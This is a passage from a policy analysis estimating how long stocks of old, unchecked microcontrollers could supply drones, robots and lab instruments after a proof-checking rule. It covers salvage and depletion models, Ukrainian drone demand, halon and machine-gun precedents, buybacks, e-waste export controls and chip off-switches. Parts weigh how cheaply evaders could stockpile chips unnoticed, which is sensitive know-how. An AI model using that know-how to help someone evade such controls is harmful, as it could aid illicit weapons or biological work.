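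Collapse OS runs on complete old computers, and users can modify it and copy it to another machine without outside software. It has not been shown to work on the improvised machines it was designed for. Dupras writes in *Running Collapse OS on real hardware* that such machines "don't exist yet". His closest example is a Sega Master System games console with a keyboard attached through an AVR chip, and he has made only one. *Dusk OS*, a related project for more modern machines, is still in development.

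In *Is Collapse OS really a practical proposition?*, Boone doubts that anyone could start from loose parts. Loading Collapse OS into a memory chip requires a working computer, which is what survivors of a collapse would be trying to build. He would be convinced if someone got the system running on 1980s hardware without help from another complete computer.

That objection doesn't apply to someone avoiding a proof-checking rule, who would have an ordinary laptop and could order custom boards. They could also use the modern surface-mounted chips that Dupras rules out. Collapse OS therefore tests reuse under much harsher conditions, and its lack of a working scavenged machine is weak evidence of how many chips people could reuse in a functioning economy.

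### Which fraction matters most

The table shows how the usable share changes when one fraction varies and the other three keep their values from the example.

| Fraction | Example | Plausible range | Resulting usable share | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected intact | 10% | 5 to 40% | 0.1 to 0.8% | Collection rates, with an allowance for shredding |
| Suitable type | 5% | 2 to 30% | 0.08 to 1.2% | Assumed |
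| Reprogrammable | 50% | 40 to 75% | 0.16 to 0.3% | Estimated from the mix of chip types |
| Working after removal | 80% | 60 to 90% | 0.15 to 0.23% | Sales of used chips, adjusted for unsorted scrap |

The usable share depends most on suitability, which has the weakest evidence, and then on collection. Better removal methods would make little difference, because even perfect removal would raise the share only from 0.2 to 0.25 per cent. The share ranges from about 0.02 per cent, or 3 million chips a year, with every fraction at its lowest value, to about 8 per cent, or roughly a billion chips a year, with every fraction at its highest.

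Multiplying averages probably gives too low an answer, because chips that meet one requirement for reuse are more likely to meet the others. Industrial controllers and computers are more likely than toys to reach a recycler, and their chips are more likely to have clear markings and rewritable memory. Suppose a fifth of discarded chips come from such equipment, with 30 per cent collected intact, 20 per cent of a suitable type and 80 per cent reprogrammable. The overall averages would still match the example if the rates for the other four-fifths were 5, 1.25 and 42.5 per cent. But the usable share would be about 0.8 per cent, four times the result of multiplying the averages, and nearly all of the usable chips would come from the industrial controllers and computers.

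The share also depends on price. At the \$62 a chip that some brokers charged in the 2021 shortage, sorting a batch of ten would be profitable even at wages of \$15 an hour, and builders would have reason to trace unmarked chips and redesign products around odd ones. If this raised the suitable share from 5 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, the usable supply would grow from 26 million to about 156 million chips a year.

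## How long could the existing stock supply devices without proof checks?

The stock of legacy chips would probably last for decades if only the makers of drones, robots and laboratory instruments used it, but about four months if the makers of everything else did too. Equipping every drone, robot and laboratory instrument sold in a year would take roughly 62 million chips. Warehouses and stockrooms might hold 5 billion suitable ones, enough for about 70 years at that rate, or 24 years if demand grew by 9 per cent a year. People building a few machines in secret would need so few chips that they would probably never run out.

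These results are rough, and the longest ones go far beyond what storage tests can support. The results depend mainly on who keeps using legacy chips after a rule takes effect.

### The depletion model

The usable loose stock, S, grows as people salvage chips and shrinks as chips fail or go into devices. If R is the number salvaged each year, d the fraction of the stock lost each year and D the yearly demand, then the stock changes at this rate:

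dS/dt = R − d × S − D

With no salvage, a starting stock of S₀ falls to the following level after t years:

S(t) = (S₀ + D/d) × exp(−d × t) − D/d

Setting this to zero gives the time until the stock runs out:

T = (1/d) × ln(1 + d × S₀/D)

The table applies the formula to a starting stock of 1 billion chips and a loss of 5 per cent a year. These are round numbers chosen to show how the model behaves.

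| Yearly demand | Time until the stock runs out | Share of chips used before they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 36 years | 36% |
| 1 billion | 1 year | 98% |
| 25 billion | 2 weeks | 99.9% |

When demand is high, the stock runs out before many chips can fail, so T is close to the stock divided by the demand. When demand is low, failures use up most of the stock. At a demand of 10 million chips a year, a stock of 1 billion lasts only 36 years instead of 100, because 640 million of the chips fail before they are used.

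Cutting demand further adds relatively little time. At 1 million chips a year, the stock lasts 79 years and 92 per cent of the chips fail unused. At 100,000 a year, it lasts 124 years. With demand this low, the stock shrinks at nearly the same rate as if nobody were using it. The supply then ends when the chips are too old to work, and a constant loss rate is probably too optimistic for chips of that age.

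Salvage can prevent the stock from running out at all. If 25 billion chips retired each year and people could reuse 0.2 per cent of them, salvage would add 50 million chips a year. With demand of 10 million, the stock would settle at the level where failures equal the surplus:

(50 million − 10 million) / 0.05 = 800 million

The stock would stay near that level as long as old devices kept retiring at the same rate. If demand (D) exceeds salvage (R), the earlier formula still applies with D − R in place of D. Salvage delays the stock running out by about 18 days at a demand of 1 billion, and by less than an hour at 25 billion.

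### Yearly sales of drones, robots and instruments

Estimates of drone sales differ widely. *Drone Industry Forecast Sees \$77 Billion Market by 2035* (Moore, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimate of 8 million drones shipped in 2025 and its forecast of more than 19 million in 2035. ABI Research's *Soaring Civil & Commercial Applications Propel Drone Market to US\$123 Billion* (2024) gives 1.5 million for 2024 and 3.32 million for 2030. The firms probably differ on which toys and military drones they count.

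Older forecasts were much less accurate. ABI Research's *Consumer Drone Shipments to Exceed 90 Million Units* (2016) predicted that more than 90 million consumer drones would ship in 2025, over eleven times Counterpoint's figure for drones of all kinds.

Robot sales are better documented. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Suppliers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

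Market reports on laboratory instruments generally give sales in money rather than units, so the estimate below assumes sales of 1 million instruments a year. DNA synthesisers are a tiny part of this category.

The number of microcontrollers in a drone depends on its design. *Trial by Flyer* (2018) describes a university course in which students build quadcopters less than 10 cm across, each with one 16 MHz microcontroller that has a built-in radio. Larger drones usually have a flight controller and a separate speed controller for each motor. The company ARK sells a board that controls four motors with four microcontrollers, for a total of five including the one in the flight controller. NXP's *KV Series Quad Motor Control* describes a design in which one microcontroller controls all four motors, for a total of two.

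The other chip counts in the table are assumptions. Many industrial robots have six joints, each with its own motor drive, and the assumed 20 chips per robot allow for those drives, safety circuits and a control panel.

| Machine | Sold per year | Microcontrollers in each | Chips needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 8 million | 5 | 40 million |
| Industrial robots | 600,000 | 20 | 12 million |
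| Professional service robots | 250,000 | 20 | 5 million |
| Laboratory instruments | 1 million (assumed) | 5 | 5 million |
| Total | | | 62 million |

The total is only 0.4 per cent of the ordinary microcontrollers shipped in 2025. Evaders would probably need far fewer chips than that, because most buyers of these machines have no reason to avoid a proof check. If 1 per cent of the machines went without a check, their makers would need about 620,000 chips a year.

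### Wartime demand

War could raise demand far above the total in the table, as it has in Ukraine. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026), the analyst Cat Buchatskiy puts Ukrainian production at about 3,000 drones in February 2022, nearly all of them imported as complete systems. She says production has since grown to 4 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video.

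Estimates for 2026 vary with the source and with the kinds of drone included:

- Independent analysts expect 5 to 6 million drones, up from about 4 million in 2025, according to TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026).
- The plan for 2026 is more than 7 million, an official of the government-backed defence technology group BRAVE1 says in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Defense Companies Moving To All Domestic Production Of Components*.
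- Ukraine's security council puts the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).
- Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, gives a planned figure of 8 to 9 million FPV drones in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

The last three figures describe plans or capacity, so the analysts' estimate is the best guide to actual output. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to Ukraine's defence ministry so far in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline, and deliveries to the ministry can grow faster than the industry's output.

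TechRadar reports that some Ukrainian officials have suggested production could pass 30 million drones a year within a few years. At five microcontrollers each, 30 million drones would need 150 million, which is less than 1 per cent of yearly microcontroller shipments.

### Replacing the round numbers

The loose stock is roughly 5 to 16 billion chips. Some are unfinished, carry a fixed program or are already promised to lawful manufacturers, so a reasonable middle estimate of the usable stock is 5 billion, with a range of 1 to 14 billion. An estimated 0.1 per cent of chips are lost each year in a dry warehouse and 0.5 per cent in a damp building. The calculations below use the higher rate to be cautious, but it is still a tenth of the rate in the round-number example.

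Salvage can't continue forever because, once makers switch to proof-checking chips, each year's discarded equipment contains fewer legacy chips. Phones and toys would stop supplying them after about five years, appliances after about twelve, and industrial equipment and vehicles after about sixteen.

If the last legacy chips had left the factory at the end of 2025, retirements would average about 15 billion a year for the first five years, 9 billion for the next seven and 5 billion for the four after that. With a usable share of 0.2 per cent, people could salvage about 29 million chips a year at first, then 17 million, then 9 million, for a total of about 300 million. Some products would last longer than average, which would spread the same chips over more years.

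Warehouses therefore hold many more usable chips than people could salvage from today's devices at ordinary prices. Even if 1 per cent of the chips in those devices were usable, salvage would eventually yield only about 1.5 billion.

| Who uses legacy chips | Yearly demand | Without salvage | With salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of 1% of drones, robots and instruments | 620,000 | Centuries | Centuries |
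| Makers of all drones, robots and instruments | 62 million | 68 years | 71 years |
| The same makers, plus makers of 30 million military drones | 212 million | 22 years | 24 years |
| Makers of all ordinary devices | 16 billion | 4 months | 4 months |

Assuming a constant inflow of 26 million salvaged chips would raise the 71 years in the second row to about 105. Ignoring the replacement of old devices can therefore make the supply look considerably larger than it is.

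The last row is plausible. Suppose a rule stopped factories from making unchecked microcontrollers but let manufacturers use up those they had. A washing-machine maker would probably do so, since its product already works with them. Within months, ordinary production could use most of the chips that evaders might otherwise have bought over decades. But if proof-checking chips were cheap and available in large numbers, manufacturers might switch at once and leave billions of unchecked chips unsold.

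### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the 71-year result and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Time until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly demand | 62 million | 620,000 to 16 billion | Centuries to 4 months |
| Usable loose stock | 5 billion | 1 to 14 billion | 20 to 150 years |
| Growth in demand | None | 0 to 9% a year | 71 to 24 years |
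| Microcontrollers per drone | 5 | 1 to 10 | 130 to 46 years |
| Yearly loss in storage | 0.5% | 0.1 to 1.5% | 82 to 55 years |
| Usable share of retired chips | 0.2% | 0.2 to 1% | 71 to 85 years |

How long the stock would last depends most on demand, because nobody knows how many makers would keep using legacy chips, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Growth in demand also has a large effect. Counterpoint's forecast implies that drone shipments will grow by about 9 per cent a year. If demand for legacy chips grew that fast, it would reach nearly 500 million a year by the time the stock ran out.

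The loss rate makes little difference. Raising it to 1.5 per cent, the rough estimate for chips with many pins aboard a ship, still leaves 55 years of supply. But the storage tests followed chips for about 20 years at most, so results beyond a few decades mean only that demand would be unlikely to exhaust the stock, not that the chips will still work.

Salvage has little effect in the model only because the warehouses start full. If lawful makers had already emptied them, salvage would be the main source, and the usable share would largely determine how much demand could be met. A usable share of 0.2 per cent would cover less than half of a demand of 62 million from the first year, while 1 per cent could meet all of it for more than 20 years if people stored the early surplus.

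In the model, all usable chips are also interchangeable. A maker whose design accepts only one type could run out much sooner. If that type made up 0.1 per cent of the stock, there would be 5 million such chips, and building 100,000 drones a year with four chips each would use them up in about 12 years. The maker would then have to redesign its circuit boards and adapt its software, as carmakers did during the pandemic chip shortage.

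### Buying before the deadline

A long delay between announcing a rule and enforcing it would give buyers time to stockpile chips, and such delays can last several years. The US defence law for fiscal 2023 bans the government from using certain Chinese-made chips, but the ban does not take effect until 23 December 2027, according to Defense Daily.

Factories could probably supply a large hoard of chips. They shipped nearly 5 billion more ordinary microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2025, so they may be able to make several billion extra a year if the older production lines are still available. Two years of extra production could add roughly 10 billion chips to the stock. At a demand of 62 million a year, that would in theory extend the supply from 71 to about 160 years. However, at an average price of about a dollar, the extra chips would cost around \$10 billion, and lawful manufacturers would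 probably buy most of them for ordinary products.

Evaders would need fewer chips. Supplying 1 per cent of drones, robots and instruments for fifty years would take about 31 million chips, which would cost about \$31 million at the average price. The chips for 1,000 machines with five microcontrollers each would cost about \$5,000. Such purchases wouldn't stand out among ordinary orders, and buyers could make them even during a fairly short notice period.

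Tighter rules don't always lead to hoarding. In May 2026 China introduced drone rules that require owners to register their drones, provide flight data and get permission to fly in restricted areas. The rules were due to take effect in July, and many owners responded by selling their drones. CNews' *Китай массово отказывается от БПЛА из-за новых строгих норм эксплуатации* (2026), a Russian report based on the Financial Times, quotes an executive at a used-drone dealer as saying that second-hand prices fell by about 30 per cent.

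Those duties apply to drones that people already own, which makes the drones less attractive to keep. A proof-checking rule limited to new chips would make old chips more attractive to keep, because they would be the only ones without a check. The Chinese case suggests that how a rule treats existing equipment influences whether people hoard it or sell it.

### Continued production and higher prices

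Any factories that kept making unchecked microcontrollers would add to R in the model, and the stock would never run out as long as R exceeded demand and losses combined. Factories with 0.4 per cent of the world's ordinary production could supply every drone, robot and laboratory instrument indefinitely. Supplying all of these plus 30 million military drones would take less than one-seventieth of the number of chips shipped in 2025.

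If new unchecked chips became scarce, their price would rise, but this would reduce demand only slightly because microcontrollers are a small part of a machine's cost. ARK's motor-control board sells for \$218.50, and its four microcontrollers would account for less than 2 per cent of that at \$1 each. If they cost \$10 each, the board would cost about 16 per cent more. That might deter a maker of cheap toys, but would hardly deter a military buyer or a determined criminal.

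Higher prices would also make more salvaged chips worth using. If this raised the usable share from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, today's devices would eventually yield about 1.8 billion chips instead of 300 million. At 62 million a year, that is 29 years' supply before losses. Makers could also use fewer chips, for example by replacing four motor controllers with one. A model with fixed demand and a fixed usable share therefore probably underestimates how long production could continue during a shortage.

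### Shortages of other parts

A microcontroller is useful only with the other parts a machine needs, so the scarcest part limits production. For a drone with a thermal camera, the limit is roughly:

Drones per year = the smallest of (microcontrollers / 5, motor drivers / 4, motion sensors / 1, radios / 1, thermal sensors / 1)

Ukraine shows how tightly the supply of other parts, such as thermal sensors, can limit drone production. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026) reports an estimate by Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the Ukrainian company Odd Systems, that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year while Ukraine needs 4 million. If Ukraine could buy all of Europe's sensors but none from elsewhere, it could build 600,000 drones with thermal cameras a year. Those drones would need only 3 million microcontrollers a year, and at that rate the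 usable stock, by the middle estimate, would last for centuries.

Other parts cause similar difficulties. Ukraine can assemble batteries but has to import the cells, and its motor makers depend on imported magnets and copper. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries told Kullab that switching entirely to Western alternatives could raise costs by up to 60 per cent and cut production by a similar proportion. Both executives work for companies that would benefit from more support, but the European Commission also accepted that there was a shortage. CNA's *China's grip on drone components complicates Europe's defence self-reliance* reports that in April 2026 the Commission let Ukraine spend an EU loan on drones with more foreign parts than the rules normally allow, because approved manufacturers could not supply enough in time.

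Manufacturers can overcome some of these shortages. The drone maker Vyriy relied on China for nearly 90 per cent of its components three years ago, and its founder says that 70 to 80 per cent now come from Ukraine. China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts also fell, from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, according to national trade figures. Kullab cautions that many parts recorded as coming from Poland or the Czech Republic were probably made in China.

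These limits come from a war and from Chinese export controls. A proof-checking rule for controllers would leave motors, magnets and simple sensors on sale, because lawful machines need them too, and someone building a few devices could buy them in ordinary shops. But satellite-navigation receivers, radio modules and some motor drivers contain small processors. If the rule also required proof checks in those processors, evaders would need old versions of these parts as well, and the stock of suitable radios or motor drivers could run out long before that of microcontrollers.

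## What could rules do about chips already made?

Rules could stop the stock of legacy chips from growing, but they could not shrink it enough to stop a determined evader, who needs only a few. Checks on whole machines, scarce materials and outside services would have far fewer items to cover and would work regardless of the chip's age. They would still miss some homemade machines built from ordinary parts.

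Two earlier bans stopped production but let people keep using what had already been made. One covered halon fire suppressants, and the other covered machine guns for American civilians.

### Halon since 1994

Halon 1301 is a gas that puts out fires in confined spaces without leaving a residue. It damages the ozone layer, so the United States ended production and imports of new halon on 1 January 1994 under the Montreal Protocol. Recycled halon has been the country's only supply since then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Halons Program*. It comes from stockpiles and decommissioned fire systems, and its remaining users include civil aircraft, older military equipment and oil and gas exploration. United Nations technical assessments in the 2010s put the world's stock of halon 1301 at roughly 40,000 tonnes.

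An early forecast for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, was that American civil aircraft would need less than 5 per cent of the halon stock projected for 1994 to keep flying until 2020 and beyond. The supply did last that long, but many other users drew on it too. Jensen Hughes, a fire-safety consultancy, reports a UN expert committee's estimate that halon 1301 for long-term uses will run out in 2035, give or take four years, which would be about 41 years after the American ban. Civil aviation still has no replacement for halon in engines and cargo compartments.

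From October 2000, a European regulation required owners to take most halon systems out of service by the end of 2003. According to a report on the EPA's website (2015), the American price of recycled halon 1301 then fell from more than \$10 a pound to a little over \$4, even though the stock was shrinking, as some of the retired European halon reached the United States.

American officials now want to protect the halon stock. EPA (2025) announced that it had intervened that July to stop 30,000 pounds (about 14 tonnes) of American halon from being destroyed in France for carbon credits. In a decision on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's website, the treaty's members attribute the uncertain supply partly to such destruction and partly to the difficulty of shipping recovered halon across borders.

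### Machine guns since 1986

In May 1986, a US law barred civilians from owning machine guns that were not already lawfully registered. About 176,000 guns qualified, and owners can still sell them with federal approval. A military-style rifle that cost around \$1,000 in the mid-1980s now sells for \$30,000 or more, roughly a tenfold rise after inflation. Because a well-kept gun lasts for generations, this supply has no obvious end date.

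The high price keeps most people out of the lawful market but has less effect on criminals, who can use cheaper, illegal devices to make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. The federal firearms agency took 5,454 of these small conversion devices into custody between 2017 and 2021. New machine guns therefore continued to appear even though the lawful stock was fixed, registered and expensive.

### Where the comparisons fail

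| | Halon 1301 | Civilian machine guns | Ordinary microcontrollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Roughly 40,000 tonnes in the 2010s | About 176,000 | About 140 billion in devices and 5 to 16 billion loose |
| Typical price | \$4 to \$10 a pound around 2000 | \$30,000 or more for a military-style rifle | About \$1 |
| Records of owners | Partial | Complete for lawful guns | Almost none |
| Lifetime of the supply | Until about 2035 | Indefinite | Months to centuries, depending on demand |

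There are about 800,000 microcontrollers in devices for every machine gun that civilians can lawfully trade. Each of those guns has a serial number and a registered owner. Many microcontrollers also have a unique number, but no authority keeps a list of who owns them. If a registry were created after the rule, the chips would already be in billions of homes, and few people would know which ones they had.

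Higher prices would also deter people much less, since a tenfold rise like the one for machine guns would add only about \$45 to the cost of a drone. Halon's main users are large organisations that want to obey the law and need a certified product, while an evader needs neither a certificate nor a reliable supplier.

As with halon, ordering people to retire old equipment can increase the supply available to others. Suppose a government had technicians replace 1 per cent of the chips now in devices, or 1.4 billion, and let the technicians sell the old ones. Even if only a tenth were usable, that would release 140 million chips, more than two years' supply for all makers of drones, robots and laboratory instruments. A replacement programme would therefore need to destroy the chips it removed.

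### Collecting and destroying old chips

A government could buy loose chips and destroy them. The whole stock would cost roughly \$5 billion to \$16 billion at about a dollar per chip, which a group of rich countries could afford, but collecting nearly all of it would be difficult. If the usable loose stock is 5 billion chips and a buyback collects 99 per cent, 50 million remain. After allowing for chips that fail in storage, that is enough to supply the makers of 1 per cent of all drones, robots and laboratory instruments for about 68 years. The buyback would have to collect more than 99.98 per cent to leave fewer than a million chips.

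Letting lawful manufacturers use up their stock would be cheaper, because they would not need compensation. It would delay the switch to proof-checking chips, and manufacturers could still lose or resell some of their stock, but most loose chips would be inside new products within months. They would then be hard to recover, and few would be usable again once people threw the products away.

Destroying electronic waste would do less, because salvage is a much smaller source. If recyclers shredded nine-tenths of the equipment that now yields usable chips, the yearly supply of salvaged chips would fall from about 26 million to 2.6 million. That is still about four times what the makers of that same 1 per cent of machines need each year.

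### Limits on exporting waste

Export rules could keep old circuit boards away from places where people can afford to take them apart by hand. The main treaty is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Since 1 January 2025, it has covered all electronic waste, including waste components and shredded material, according to its secretariat's questions and answers. The exporting country must notify the importing country and any transit countries, and obtain their written consent before the shipment leaves. Previously, exporters could ship non-hazardous electronic waste without this procedure. A separate amendment requires the richer countries that accept it to ban exports of electronic waste to poorer ones, but only if the waste is hazardous.

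These controls depend on whether a country considers an item waste. Under the treaty's guidelines, electrical equipment includes components that people can remove, test and reuse. A bag of tested microcontrollers could therefore count as used equipment in some countries and need no consent. Countries also differ on whether equipment sent abroad for repair is waste. *Solving the Wrong Problem?* (Ansari, 2026) points out that exporters have long exploited this uncertainty by declaring broken devices as second-hand goods.

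Even perfect border controls would miss most of the supply. Ansari cites an estimate that 5.1 million tonnes of electronic waste crossed borders in 2022, or 8.2 per cent of the total. If chips followed the same pattern, about a billion of the 13 billion microcontrollers retired each year would cross a border. Controls might affect salvage more than this share suggests, since Guiyu depended on imported waste. Keeping boards in high-wage countries would also raise the cost of salvage, to perhaps two dollars a chip for small batches. That price might deter a recycler but would hardly matter to someone building a few machines.

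Enforcement reaches only a small part of the trade. In late 2025, 120 countries took part in Operation Demeter XI, a customs operation against illegal waste, and stopped 15,509 tonnes of waste of all kinds, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canada prevents illegal export of over one million kilograms of waste* (2026). Canada's share included old batteries, oil and plastic as well as electronics. The total equals 0.3 per cent of the electronic waste that crossed borders in 2022, although the operation lasted less than a year and much cross-border trade is legal.

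False labels make inspection harder. In March 2026, Thai officials inspected 18 suspect containers at the port of Laem Chabang. Nation Thailand's *18 falsely declared e-waste containers seized at Laem Chabang* (2026) reports that twelve of them, carrying 285 tonnes labelled as scrap metal from Haiti, also held circuit boards. Malaysia, formerly one of the main importers of e-waste, began enforcing a complete ban on it in April 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Malaysia tightens fight against toxic trade with e-waste ban* (2026). Such bans could push the trade elsewhere, as China's did.

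The consent procedure also slows lawful trade. At a meeting in June 2026, the European Union asked for ways to deal with countries that do not answer requests, and African countries wanted clearer rules on when silence counts as consent (Down To Earth, *Basel Convention advances work on e-waste, textiles, hazardous waste*, 2026). The treaty's members will hold their next full conference in April 2027.

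### The American bill

The United States is the largest gap in the convention's coverage. It signed but never ratified the convention, which has 191 parties, according to Mondaq's *Basel Convention Parties To Review Options For Addressing Waste Textiles At OEWG-15* (2026). Those parties may not trade covered waste with the United States without a separate agreement that meets the convention's requirements.

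A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Secure E-Waste Export and Recycling Act* (SEERA, 2025), would ban exports of electronic waste from the United States. Its stated purpose is to stop the waste from becoming a source of counterfeit parts. Exporters could still ship tested, working electronics, repaired recalled products, and material that has already been destroyed. They would have to join a public register and report the contents and final recipient of each shipment.

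SEERA would leave out many microcontrollers. It excludes household appliances with electronic features and the electronic parts of motor vehicles, which together contained about a fifth of the ordinary microcontrollers retired worldwide in 2025. Industrial machinery isn't on its list of covered products, although the commerce secretary could add it. Industrial controllers are probably among the best sources of reusable chips. The bill also wouldn't restrict buyers inside the United States, who might find more old boards on sale if recyclers could no longer export them.

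Members of Congress have introduced versions of SEERA about half a dozen times since 2015, and none has passed as a separate bill, according to Resource Recycling. In 2022, negotiators removed its text from a larger bill that became law. The latest version went to a House committee in April 2025 and apparently has not advanced. An association of American electronics recyclers supports it, while a broader scrap-industry association has opposed earlier versions.

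Supporters of an export ban can cite real cases. In 2019, a court sentenced an American distributor to nearly four years in prison for selling salvaged Chinese chips as new, and some of those chips ended up in a classified weapons system. But the recyclers' association, which described the case in Waste Advantage, would gain business from a ban. It claims the bill would create up to 42,000 jobs.

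The US government can restrict scrap exports without a new law. In August 2026, the Commerce Department banned unlicensed exports of tungsten scrap and of black mass, the powder left after the first stage of battery recycling. Mondaq's *New U.S. Restrictions On Export Of Black Mass From Recycling Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) notes that the presidential order behind the ban covers other waste containing critical minerals, so officials could perhaps extend the ban to circuit boards. If domestic smelters then bought those boards for their metal, smelting would destroy the chips.

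### Proof of origin

A rule could require manufacturers to show where every controller in a new machine came from. Old chips would not need records, because any chip without one would count as a legacy chip. Factories would create about 16 billion records a year for ordinary microcontrollers. At 100 bytes each, these would take up only 1.6 terabytes, so they would be easy to store.

False records are a greater risk. Relabelled chips have passed through several dealers and into military aircraft, which shows that invoices and printed markings are weak evidence. A proof-checking chip could provide stronger evidence by using a secret key to answer a cryptographic challenge, which a relabelled legacy chip could not do without the key.

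Proof of origin helps an honest manufacturer avoid old or counterfeit parts. Someone evading the rules won't ask for it, and a home-made machine has no buyer to ask for it. Records of origin matter only when someone checks them, such as when an owner registers a drone, insures a factory robot or takes a synthesiser in for servicing.

### Retrofitting existing devices

Replacing all 140 billion installed microcontrollers would take nearly nine years of world production, with none left for new products. Software updates would be quicker, but most of these chips have no internet connection, and an update can't make a chip tamper-resistant.

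A retrofit limited to dangerous machines is far more practical. The world's 5 million factory robots contain perhaps 100 million microcontrollers, fewer than the industry makes in three days. The new chips would cost little, but engineers would have to redesign and recertify each machine model. They could sometimes leave the old controller in place and put a proof-checking device between it and the motors or valves. That device would have to be hard to remove, or the owner could reconnect the old wires.

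Retrofits protect lawful owners against hackers and misuse by staff. They would not remove the loose stock of chips, and would add to it unless the rules also required the old parts to be destroyed.

### Expiry dates and off-switches

New chips could stop working unless their owner regularly renewed a licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes this for AI accelerators. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some essential operation, such as addition or moving data. The design works as follows:

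1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, usually through the owner.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops work when it reaches zero.

The chip needs permission to keep running because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a hidden chip with no connection. The system is hard to defeat because an attacker would have to disable most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

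This protection is too large for a microcontroller. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks take 400 million. Petrie compares this with the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 accelerator, where it would be 0.5 per cent of the total. But it is 16 times the number in the 512 KB of working memory in a common 32-bit microcontroller, which uses about 25 million transistors at the usual six per bit. The microcontroller could hold one block, or a few, but they would be much easier to attack.

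Licence renewal is another obstacle. Giving each of 140 billion chips a new licence every day would require issuing 1.6 million licences a second, and most devices have no connection to receive them through. In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off, so a thermostat would need a new licence after every power cut. He warns that losing the signing keys would permanently disable every chip that depended on them, and says licences should last for days in case communications fail. A data centre's operator could plan for such failures much more easily than the owner of a pacemaker or a water pump.

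An expiry mechanism would still prevent some growth in the stock if governments could introduce it before proof-checking hardware was ready. At current production, each year of delay adds about 16 billion ordinary chips. If 0.2 to 1 per cent of these eventually prove reusable, that is 32 to 160 million usable chips for each year of delay, even if no chips are left in warehouses when the rule begins.

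### Checks on machines and materials

Whole machines are easier to regulate than the chips inside them because people buy far fewer of them. Buyers take roughly 10 million drones, robots and laboratory instruments a year, compared with 16 billion ordinary microcontrollers. A law could ban the use of uncertified machines however old their controllers are, and it could cover machines people already own, as China's 2026 drone rules do.

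Rules could also apply checks to scarce materials, as Ukraine's shortage of thermal sensors suggests. Good candidates come from few factories, have no easy substitute, and wear out or get used up, so existing stocks run down quickly. Motors and batteries are poor candidates because lawful products use them so widely.

Several of these checks could apply to DNA synthesis. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and confirm who the customer is. The screening runs on the company's computers, so an old microcontroller in the customer's laboratory doesn't affect it. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it from a company. But the machine still needs specialised chemicals and maintenance, and suppliers could require proof that it is registered and screens the sequences it is asked to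 make. A laboratory with a synthesiser and a large store of chemicals could avoid those checks for a time.

The law on screening is weaker than the technology. In 2024, a White House framework required researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from companies that screen. It did not bind private buyers. In May 2025, an executive order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Members of Congress have proposed a general screening duty since 2023, but at the start of 2026 the United States had no such law. Britain's guidance, also from 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

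If governments have not yet required a software check from a fairly small industry, they will probably take much longer to require tamper-resistant hardware in every synthesiser. The software check would also be useful sooner, because it doesn't depend on how many old chips exist.

### Why AI accelerators are easier to count

Research on AI agreements deals more directly with hidden hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must confirm both that declared computing follows the rules and that there is no significant undeclared computing. Undeclared computing could take place in a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on a large number of chips spread over many sites.

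The paper describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. The three technical methods use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure power use or other physical signals. Some of the external devices could be retrofitted to existing accelerators. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images could provide additional evidence. Baker and colleagues warn that evaders could probably get around the technical methods until research makes considerable progress.

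These methods suit large projects. The paper covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and excludes smaller activities by design. A hidden project of that size has a large power supply and many employees, any of whom might reveal it. The table compares 10,000 accelerators with 10,000 microcontrollers, assuming 700 watts for an H100 and a quarter of a watt for a common 32-bit microcontroller.

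| 10,000 chips | Approximate price | Power when running |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators at \$30,000 each | \$300 million | 7 megawatts |
| Microcontrollers at \$1 each | \$10,000 | 2.5 kilowatts |

The accelerators would use as much electricity as several thousand homes, and the microcontrollers about as much as a kettle. At 0.3 grams each, the microcontrollers would weigh 3 kilograms and fit in a shopping bag.

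Rules on microcontrollers would also leave less room for missed chips. An agreement on large-scale AI can still work if inspectors miss a hundred accelerators, because the projects it covers need far more than that. But five missed microcontrollers are enough for a drone, and no method in the paper would find them, except perhaps a tip from someone who knew the builder.

### Costs to repair, recycling and privacy

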